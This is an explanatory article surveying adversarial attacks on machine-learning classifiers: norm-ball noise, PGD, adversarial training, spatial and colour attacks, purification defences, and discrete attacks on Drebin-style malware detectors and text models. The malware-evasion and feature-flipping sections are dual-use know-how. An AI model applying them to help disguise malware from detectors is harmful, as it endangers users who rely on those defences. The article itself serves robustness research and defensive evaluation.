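# Non-additive perturbations in adversarial attacks: why image-style noise does not carry over to malware and other domains

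## Adversarial examples and the additive noise model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. In the textbook case, an attacker adds a pattern to a photograph's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly then mislabels it, often with high confidence. The input can also be an email, a sound recording, a stream of network traffic or a computer program.

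Spammers and malware authors were disguising their work long before anyone altered photographs to fool a classifier. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the research back more than twenty years to Lowd and Meek's finding that a spammer could get past a filter by padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits two groups with later, independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

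Researchers disagree on what counts as an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Much of the work it surveyed used the term more narrowly, for an input that the model handled correctly until it was changed slightly. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), still includes similarity to the original input in its definition and gives distance as its example of how to measure that similarity.

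### Searching inside a norm ball

A classifier assigns a label to an input by computing a score for each possible label and picking the label with the highest score. With only two labels, such as malicious and benign, it can compute a single score and compare it with a threshold. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on examples with known labels. The gradient of that loss with respect to the input has one entry per input coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate increased slightly. An attacker can use these entries to decide whether to increase or decrease each coordinate to raise the loss.

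An attacker's knowledge of the system limits which perturbations they can compute. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might know, for example, which features a model uses but not its weights. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a lot, and researchers run them mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

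The standard white-box attack takes an input x with correct label y and looks for a vector d that solves

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. The set of all inputs within that budget is the norm ball around x. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, write the change out coordinate by coordinate: (x₁, …, xₙ) becomes (x₁ + d₁, …, xₙ + dₙ), and each dᵢ can take its own value so long as the total stays within budget. They call this the additive threat model. The choice of norm decides what the budget limits. The L∞ norm caps the largest change to any single coordinate, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the L0 norm counts how many coordinates changed at all.

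Attacks on images usually use an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a physical reason for such a budget. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel in 8 bits and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger, so that reason no longer applies, and the budget rests on the looser assumption that people will not notice or mind the change. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that combine a random starting image with a norm budget.

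A linear score shows most clearly why such small changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants a higher score raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each change adds only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the score, but together the 1,000 changes add 0.3. A score that was 0.2 below the threshold would then be 0.1 above it.

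Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.03 at random, with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and the typical shift is about 0.0095, roughly thirty times smaller than the attack's 0.3. The attack is stronger because all of its changes push the output in the same direction, so its effect grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, the shift would be 3, even though each input still moves by only 0.03.

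Goodfellow and colleagues turned this arithmetic into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and sets

d = ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

For a linear score, this is exactly the best attack within the L∞ budget. For a deep network it is a guess that the network behaves roughly linearly near x, and the guess turned out to be good enough to do damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. (The budget is generous, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits.)

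The authors' conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear has not entirely held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its sign-method counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Adding up 1,000 small pushes therefore gives the exact change in a linear score, but only a rough estimate for a deep network.

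If the network bends, it makes sense to take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

next x = Π( current x + α · sign(gradient) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the ball to the nearest point within it. For the L∞ norm this is simple clipping: a pixel that has drifted 0.04 from its original value under a budget of 0.03 goes back to 0.03. The search usually starts from a random point in the ball.

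Such a search may not find the worst point, because the loss has many separate local maxima. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images. The maxima were far apart but had nearly the same loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They did not prove it, but PGD has been the standard benchmark ever since.

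### Adversarial training

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training picks the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

For each batch of examples, the trainer attacks the current model, then updates the weights using the altered inputs and their original labels.

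Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step sign method for the inner attack and trained on equal parts clean and altered digits. Their network's error rate on sign-method examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the coin-toss arithmetic, and error stayed between 86% and 91%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that when the one-step method is used with larger budgets, the network learns to recognise the narrow set of examples that the method produces and has no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples worked better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their PGD-trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

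The 46% figure compares well with the results of other defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven only appeared to work, because they denied the attacker a usable gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. PGD-based adversarial training did not have this problem, and its accuracy under the paper's attacks was 47%.

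Robust accuracy has improved since, but adversarially trained models are less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under a standard suite of four attacks at the same budget. About a quarter of the test images are therefore still misclassified, or can be made so by a perturbation inside the ball that the defenders chose. Across 186 adversarially trained models in four benchmark settings, average accuracy on clean images was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from comparing older network designs with newer ones. Against ordinary models of matching or similar design, the gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

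Adversarial training also comes without a guarantee. The attack used in training may not find the inner maximum, so, as Brau and colleagues explain, the trainer is minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They study networks that do have a guarantee. If there is a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the input moves, the gap between the top two scores gives a radius within which the label cannot change. This is a stronger claim, but it is still defined by distance and does not cover changes that fall outside the radius.

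### How a malware detector reads an app

Everything so far applies to any input that is a list of numbers, not just to pictures. A program has to be converted into such a list before a model can score it, and the function that converts it is called the feature mapping. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) writes this function as φ(z) = x, where z is the real object and x is the vector of numbers. The vectors belong to feature space, and the objects, whether apps, documents or images, belong to problem space.

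The most widely studied mapping for Android apps comes from Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), a detector designed to run on a phone. Drebin scans an app's code and its manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it needs, without running the app. It collects strings that identify the permissions the app requests, the hardware it uses, its components, the sensitive system functions it calls, and the network addresses it contains. The whole dataset contained roughly 545,000 different strings. Each string has its own coordinate in an app's vector, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. For example, an app that sends premium text messages has a 1 for the SEND_SMS permission and a 1 for telephony hardware.

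Nearly all of the vector is zeros, since an average app has about 48 of the 545,333 features, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018). Drebin's score is linear, as in the 1,000-input example, so it is the sum of the weights of the strings that are present. Drebin flags an app if this sum exceeds a threshold. In tests on 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, it caught 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps.

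More than a decade later, the zero-one vector is still the predominant encoding in this line of work, as Herzog and colleagues note. Most later detectors, however, keep only about 10,000 of the strings. On a dataset of 224,965 apps from Google Play, a 10,000-string vocabulary retained a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year. The model cannot distinguish two apps that differ only in the discarded strings.

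Malware researchers also use the word "additive", but in a different sense. For Laidlaw and Feizi, an additive change adds a number to each coordinate, and the number may be negative, as when a pixel is darkened. For Herzog and colleagues, an additive attack inserts code or data into an app and removes nothing, so every string the detector extracted before is still there. In the feature vector, zeros may become ones but not the reverse. Attackers commonly work this way because removing parts of a malicious app risks breaking it, and some defences exploit the restriction. Inserting a large block of code is additive in this second sense, though it does not resemble faint noise. It is clearer to keep "additive perturbation" for added noise and to call an attack that only inserts content an "addition-only attack". A non-additive perturbation is then any change that small added noise does not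 naturally describe, such as a rotated photograph, a swapped word or a rewritten function.

### Four assumptions behind the noise model

The norm-ball attack and the training method built on it depend on four assumptions. These are easy to overlook because pixels nearly satisfy them.

The additive noise model assumes that input coordinates can vary continuously and independently. PGD requires inputs that can change in small steps, and the shift of 0.3 in the linear example requires all 1,000 inputs to change at once, each in its own best direction. NIST lists the "continuous domain" as an advantage of working with images. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, so that feature cannot change by 0.03. In network traffic or a financial table, changing one field often forces a change in another.

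Any grid of pixel values within the permitted range is an image that a screen can display. A search that ends anywhere in the ball around the original image therefore produces a usable image, provided the values stay in range. But an arbitrary vector of zeros and ones may not correspond to any working app.

Adversarial training copies the original label onto each altered input, which assumes that a small distance leaves the meaning unchanged. Even for images, this assumption holds only within limits. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so that no classifier could label it correctly. An image can also keep its meaning when the distance is large. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice but which is a large change in any of the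 usual norms. Rotations and recolouring raise the same difficulty. For malware, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) replaced the requirement that an image look the same with the requirement that a program behave the same, and distance between feature vectors does not measure behaviour.

The additive noise model assumes that the attacker can set the model's input directly. This is nearly true for a digital image, because the pixels are the input. A malware author instead submits an app, which the detector's feature mapping converts into a vector of numbers. To reach a chosen vector, the malware author would have to invert that mapping, which is generally impossible. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat an attack computed on the vector alone as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker could achieve,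 and they test changes that an attacker could make to the app itself.

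## Image changes that are not added noise

The noise model leaves out many image changes that people barely notice, and rotation is among the simplest. Rotating an image by five degrees moves each pixel by about 0.087 times its distance from the centre, which is 1.4 pixels at the side of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image and 13 pixels at the side of a photograph 299 pixels wide. A person sees the same object, slightly tilted, but pixel distance compares the two images position by position, so each point on the object is compared with whatever has moved into its place.

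Even the one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues describe can far exceed the usual noise budget of 8/255 per pixel. If a 32×32 greyscale image is black (0) on the left half and white (1) on the right, sliding it one pixel to the right turns the 32 pixels along the boundary from white to black. Each changes by 1, about 32 times the budget, and the L2 distance between the two images is √32, or about 5.7. Noise that changes all 1,024 pixels by 8/255 has an L2 distance of only 1.0. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) note in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that closeness in a norm is sufficient for images to look alike, but not necessary.

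Any change to an image can formally be written as added noise d, the altered image minus the original, but covering a change such as a shift can require a very large noise budget. An L∞ ball that contains the shifted image needs a budget of 1, and a ball that size contains every possible image. An L2 budget of 5.7 would also allow noise of 45/255 on every pixel. Adversarial training on such a ball would include images that no longer fit the original label. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for defences that try to recover the clean image, because a ball that large may hold plausible images from several classes and the defence may return an image from the wrong class.

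### Rotations and warps

A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, an angle θ and two displacements a and b. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, trying 775 combinations on each image. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.0% to 31.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A 30-degree tilt is easy to see, but the object usually stays recognisable. Rotation pushes the corners out of the frame, so the researchers repeated the test on a larger black canvas that kept the whole picture. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 6.6%.

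Gradient search is a poor way to find the worst rotation or shift. Picking the worst of ten random transformations cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.1%, while 200 steps of gradient search, with full access to the model, left it at 62.7%. When PGD searches for noise, the local maxima it finds have similar losses, but over angles and shifts many local maxima have low loss, and the search gets stuck on them. A defender who tested only with gradients would therefore overestimate the model's robustness. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder test, with rotation limited to 7.5 degrees and shifts to 3.2 pixels, in which gradient search cut accuracy from 92.4% to 56.0%. An exhaustive search would probably have cut it further.

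A warp moves each pixel by its own amount. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, describe it with a flow field, which gives every position a small displacement (Δu, Δv). The new image takes its value at each position from the displaced position in the original:

x′(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the method averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8. Sampling 0.3 of a pixel to the right gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. This movement changes the value by 0.18, nearly six times the usual noise budget, but it would change nothing in a patch of plain sky.

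Because the new value varies smoothly with the displacement, the attacker can search with gradients. The search minimises the sum of two terms. One falls as the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label, and the other adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. The second term is zero if the whole image slides sideways, but large if neighbouring pixels move far apart. Xiao and colleagues reached the chosen wrong label for 99.6% and 98.8% of images on two CIFAR-10 networks. Their penalty discourages distortion without capping it. Jordan and colleagues limited displacements to 1.6 pixels and still cut an undefended network's accuracy to 1.75%.

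A single warp can be used for a whole dataset. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to produce one flow field and one noise pattern to apply to every image. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, noise alone with a budget of 0.04 fooled the model on 90.6% of test images, and adding a slight warp raised this to 97.8%. But the warp accounts for only part of the paper's improvement over earlier universal attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best earlier method had a fooling rate of 66.6%, the new generator reached 84.3% with noise alone, and adding the warp raised this to 89.6%. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, the warp added about one percentage point.

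### One function for every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi studied attacks that apply a single function to every pixel, so that

(x₁, …, xₙ) becomes (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

The ReColorAdv attack treats each colour as a point in three dimensions and searches for a function that maps each colour to a new one. Two pixels with the same value in the original must still match afterwards, so outlines and shading survive and the change can be larger before anyone notices. One constraint limits how far any colour can move, and a penalty keeps similar colours moving in similar directions. In ordinary red-green-blue values, the limit on movement was about 25/255, three times the usual limit for added noise.

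The stronger version works in CIELUV, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. It cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Accuracy was still only 4.1% when every image was converted to greyscale before classification.

Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that noise and functional changes together can produce images that neither can produce alone. Their theorem applies to a greyscale image with at least two pixels. The noise may change each pixel by up to ε₁, and the function may multiply the whole image by any number between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. The theorem also requires at least one pixel to be brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

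The proof constructs such an image by darkening every pixel as much as allowed and then brightening one. Suppose ε₁ is 0.03, ε₂ is 0.1, and two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.8. Darkening by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. Noise alone cannot produce this pair, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, more than the 0.03 limit. Multiplication alone cannot produce it either, because it scales every pixel by the same factor, and here the factors are 0.96 and 0.9. The brightness condition ensures that darkening changes some pixel by more than noise could.

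Jordan and colleagues had proved a similar result for noise and warps. Warps can make large changes at sharp edges but almost none in flat areas, where noise is more useful, so a combined attack has new options on images that contain both. These theorems show that combining perturbations enlarges the set of reachable images, but whether the new images fool a classifier has to be tested by experiment.

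### Blur, patches and physical objects

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, k, and convolving the image x with it gives the blurred image, x′ = x * k. An attacker can choose the weights. Nan and colleagues started from a 5×5 kernel of equal weights, each 0.04, and let the attacker change each weight by up to 0.025. Accuracy fell from 96.7% to 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.1% to 57.4% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Every kernel within those limits blurs the image noticeably, so some of the loss would occur without an attacker.

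A patch attack replaces part of the image outright:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern. The pattern can take any pixel values, so the L∞ distance can reach its maximum even though most of the image is unchanged. A 7×7 patch covers less than 5% of a 32×32 image. Placing it at the centre cut accuracy to 13.7% on the traffic signs and 10.7% on CIFAR-10.

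Patches also suit attacks on physical objects, since an attacker can print one and stick it on. Nan and colleagues note that optical films can also produce blur and distortion physically. Faint pixel noise is harder to reproduce physically, and Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that ordinary variation in the scene could overwhelm it, while a large uniform change might survive.

Natural noise can make a patch more damaging. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, was 60.85% accurate under patches alone and 12.49% accurate when the images also contained impulse noise. This noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values and was not optimised against the model. Transformer classifiers, which combine information from across the whole image, kept much more of their accuracy. Testing patches only on clean images can therefore understate the damage they do in use.

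### Measuring what people notice

If pixel distance is a poor measure of visible change, a better measure might be used to limit how much an attacker can alter an image. Two candidates are SSIM, which compares local structure such as contrast, and LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a trained neural network. LPIPS agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

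Jordan and colleagues used both measures to compare attacks on a network trained against noise and warps. Noise with a budget of 8/255 left accuracy at 36.1%. Adding a warp of at most 0.4 pixels cut accuracy to 22.8%, and the altered images were closer to the originals on both measures than with noise alone.

They then ran attacks that minimised LPIPS directly, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. Every attack succeeded, and allowing warps as well as noise reduced the LPIPS distance by about a third. The SSIM difference, which the attacks did not optimise, also fell by about a third, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from exploiting flaws in the neural network that computes LPIPS.

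### Robustness to one change and not another

Jordan and colleagues concluded in 2019 that networks are robust only to the classes of change they have been trained on. Their noise-trained network scored 38.1% under noise and 14.0% under warps, while their warp-trained network scored 23.9% under warps and 0.4% under noise. "Only" is a little too strong, because an undefended network scored 1.75% under warps, so noise training did give weak protection against them.

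Laidlaw and Feizi added colour changes to the comparison. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks in per cent.

| Trained against | No attack | Noise | Colour | Warp | All three combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Colour | 88.7 | 5.7 | 45.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Warp | 82.7 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
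| All three combined | 88.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Noise training protected against colour changes slightly better than colour training did, but colour training gave little protection against noise. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that noise and colour attacks have more in common with each other than with warps, because both alter pixels in place, while a warp moves content between pixels. That fits the weak results for warps but does not explain why noise training helps against colour changes more than colour training helps against noise. Training on all three changes at once left the network weaker against noise than noise training alone, and accuracy under the combined attack was 3.6%.

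Engstrom and colleagues found that noise training barely helped against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training on rotations and shifts worked much better. For each training image, they tried ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the worst. At test time, they took a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies. Together these steps raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10, but only to 56% on ImageNet.

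### Undoing the change

Another way to defend a classifier is purification, which cleans up an image before it is classified. Recent purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, to nudge the input towards more plausible images. This suits small added noise, but a warped traffic sign needs its pixels moved back, and nudging may leave it warped or turn it into a different sign.

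NAPPure, the defence that Nan and colleagues published in October 2025, estimates the clean image and the change together. Let z be the image received, x a guess at the clean image, and e the parameters of the change, such as a flow field or a blur kernel. The method looks for the x and e that minimise

(implausibility of x) + λ₁ · (size of e) + λ₂ · ‖z − f(x, e)‖²

The diffusion model supplies the first term. The second favours mild changes, and the third requires that applying the change to the guessed image gives back the image received. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The search starts with x equal to z and no change, then adjusts x and e in turn, usually for 500 rounds. A large difference in pixels now carries only a small penalty if a small warp explains it. If f simply adds e to x, and e can be anything, the last two terms no longer restrict x, and the method reduces to an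 existing purifier that only makes the image more plausible.

The figures below show percentage accuracy under attack on the traffic signs. DiffPure is a standard diffusion purifier, and adversarial training used the same kind of image change as the test.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Warp | Noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
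| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| NAPPure, told the kind of change | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure, not told | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

NAPPure averaged 70.8% over the three non-additive attacks, against 43.2% for DiffPure and 33.8% for adversarial training. To get that average, Nan and colleagues specified which kind of change the defence should undo and tuned the weights separately for each kind. A version without this information averaged 56.9%, though it still chose from the same four kinds of change. When one attack combined all four at reduced strength, this version scored 54.5% and DiffPure scored 30.0%.

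The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Against patches on CIFAR-10, NAPPure scored 76.8% and adversarial training 76.4%. On ImageNet, NAPPure scored 21.5% to DiffPure's 20.8% under blur, but 21.5% to 7.8% under warps. Each dataset's test used 512 images. The scores may overestimate robustness, because an attacker has to compute gradients through hundreds of rounds of adjustment, and Athalye and colleagues showed that a defence can easily look robust when usable gradients are hard to get.

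### Training on several kinds of change

In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) offer a reason why it is hard to train one network against both noise and colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For very small budgets, the damage noise can do grows with the length of g, and the damage a colour change can do grows with the size of the part of g that points along colour directions. A useful classifier must respond to the features that distinguish the classes. If those features lie partly in colour, a network that ignores colour has to respond more strongly to everything else.

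Suppose the useful direction is (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate is colour, and the classifier needs the dot product of g with this direction to be at least 1. The shortest g that works is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. If g has no colour part, the shortest is (0, 1.25), so noise of the same size does 25% more damage. The argument covers only tiny changes and total insensitivity to colour, so it predicts a conflict but not its size in practice.

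The conflict was large in experiments. Xie and colleagues trained several defences on two noise attacks and five colour attacks, using CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. One defence, RAMP, scored 25.5% under L∞ noise and 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE. Another, MNG, scored 4.7% under L∞ noise and 30.3% under ACE.

The paper's own method, TaFD, relies on the fact that noise mostly alters fine detail while colour changes affect broad areas. It predicts the kind of attack from this pattern and sends the image to a part of the network trained for that kind. TaFD scored 13.6% under the noise attack and 37.4% under ACE. Its average over all seven attacks was 31.9%, compared with 25.6% for the next best defence. Five of the seven are colour attacks, so the average favours defences that do well on colour. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, TaFD came third with the same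 type of network, scoring 12.2% compared with 14.1% for MNG.

TaFD trained on the same attacks it was tested on. PUAT, another defence in the comparison, trains on altered images from a generative model instead of on those attacks, so its results are closer to a test on unforeseen changes. On CIFAR-10 it scored 25.5% under L∞ noise, 3.6% under warps and 1.2% under ACE.

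## Discrete inputs such as bits, bytes and words

Unlike a pixel's brightness, many inputs cannot change slightly. A Drebin feature is either 0 or 1, a byte in a program file has one of 256 values, and each word in a message comes from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can still compute a gradient for such inputs, but the modified input must contain only permitted values.

### Steps that round away

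The noise attack on the linear score with 1,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01 moved each input by 0.03 and raised the score by 0.3. If every input must be 0 or 1, an input moved from 0 to 0.03 rounds back to 0, and one moved from 1 to 0.97 rounds back to 1. Rounding undoes all 1,000 changes, so the score returns to its original value.

To get the same shift of 0.3, the attacker has to flip 30 whole features, since each flip in the right direction adds 0.01. The total movement is still 30 (1,000 × 0.03 before, 30 × 1 now), but the L∞ distance has risen from 0.03 to 1. An L∞ budget is useless for zero-one vectors, because any budget below 1 allows no change and a budget of 1 allows every vector. Researchers usually limit the number of flips instead, which is an L0 budget.

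With a linear score, the gradient at least ranks the flips correctly. It can mislead when features interact. Suppose a detector computes a malware score from two features,

score = 2 − a − b + 3ab

and an attacker who starts at a = 0, b = 0 wants to lower it from 2. The gradient at that point is −1 for each feature, which favours raising both and predicts a score of 0. Raising one feature does lower the score, to 1. Raising both brings it to 3, because the 3ab term has no effect until both features are present.

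Taking small steps and rounding at the end does not help here. If a and b rise together, the gradient reaches zero at a = b = 1/3, where the score is 1.67, and the search stops. Rounding then returns both features to 0, so the attacker gains nothing, although a single flip would have worked.

### Bytes and words are labels

Zero-one features have a meaningful order, since 1 means present and 0 means absent, but byte values often do not. In the machine code of an ordinary PC, an instruction that begins with byte 116 jumps to another place in the program if two values were equal. Adding 1 to that byte makes the instruction jump if they were not equal. A word's identifier is its position in a vocabulary list, so adding 1 gives whichever word comes next.

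Models therefore use these numbers only to look up a row in a table, called an embedding. Each byte or word has its own row of numbers, which training adjusts. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers and run PGD on them as if they were pixels. But PGD will almost always stop at a point that matches no row in the table, and no text would produce that input. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier work added noise to word embeddings without creating any real text.

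If the attacker moves to the nearest row, the text can stay the same or change its meaning. Suppose "good" has the row (0.8, 0.3) and "bad" has the row (0.6, 0.3). After a move of 0.05 towards "bad", the nearest word is still "good", so the text is unchanged. After a move of 0.12, the nearest word is "bad", and the sentence has the opposite meaning. Opposites often lie close together in embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. Some attacks use a "counter-fitted" embedding, which pulls synonyms together and pushes opposites apart.

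### Relaxing and rounding

One common approach is to relax each feature to any value between 0 and 1, run an ordinary gradient attack, and round the result. The usual rule rounds at 0.5, while a random alternative turns 0.7 into 1 with a probability of 70%. Either rule can ruin a successful attack. If the attack raised three features from 0 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, rounding at 0.5 removes all three changes.

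Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, proposed a rounding rule that ranks features by how far they moved in the relaxed result. It flips them one at a time, starting with the one that moved furthest, and stops once the model's classification changes. They tested it on Android apps, using Drebin features and a vocabulary of 10,000 strings. The gain was largest for an attack that minimises L2 distance, which tends to make many small fractional changes. Against an undefended network, this attack succeeded 100% of the time with the new rule and 49.5% with the next best rule. For an attack designed to change few features, the figures were 100% and 94.9%.

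They also built σ-binary, an attack specifically for zero-one vectors. It penalises a smooth approximation of the number of flips during the gradient search, then applies the new rounding. They tested it against an undefended network and seven defended ones. Four of the defences add a second model that flags suspicious inputs, two use adversarial training (AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA), and one, PAD-SMA, does both. The table shows attack success rates (%) under different limits on the number of changed features.

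| Detector | At most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Second model only (four defences) | 91.2–97.5 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.4 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.3 | 65.2 | 96.6 | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 13 |

Flagging suspicious inputs gave almost no protection on its own, because the attacker knew about the second model and searched for vectors that evaded both. This knowledge made a large difference even against PAD-SMA, where an attacker who ignored the second model succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

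PAD-SMA had looked much stronger in an earlier evaluation, where none of 15 gradient attacks succeeded more than 16.6% of the time. The new attack explains only part of the difference, because a version of PGD run for 10,000 steps with tuned settings and the new rounding succeeded 79.9% of the time. Weak testing seems to explain much of the earlier result, as it did for the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. PAD-SMA also wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless apps, compared with 3.1% for the undefended network.

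These are white-box attacks on feature vectors, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not rebuild any apps, so the success rates are upper limits.

### Scoring and searching for swaps

HotFlip, the method that Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced, avoids rounding by considering only complete swaps. It represents each character as a list with one position for every character in the alphabet, containing a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Replacing character p with character q lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change in loss is

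(gradient entry for q) − (gradient entry for p)

This is called a first-order estimate because it assumes the loss keeps changing at its current rate throughout the swap. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single swaps. Testing each one would take 13,800 runs of the model, whereas a single gradient computation estimates the effect of all of them.

HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap, because adding up the estimates for several swaps would repeat the mistake in the two-feature example. In that example, once a is 1, the gradient for b changes from −1 to +2, so the search leaves b unchanged and the score stays at 1.

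Greedy search, which makes the best available swap at each step, can miss useful combinations. Suppose the score is 2 + a + b − 4ab, where a and b are bits that start at 0. Flipping either bit alone raises the score from 2 to 3, but flipping both lowers it to 0. A greedy attacker who wants a low score would never make the first flip. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions at each step instead of only the best one.

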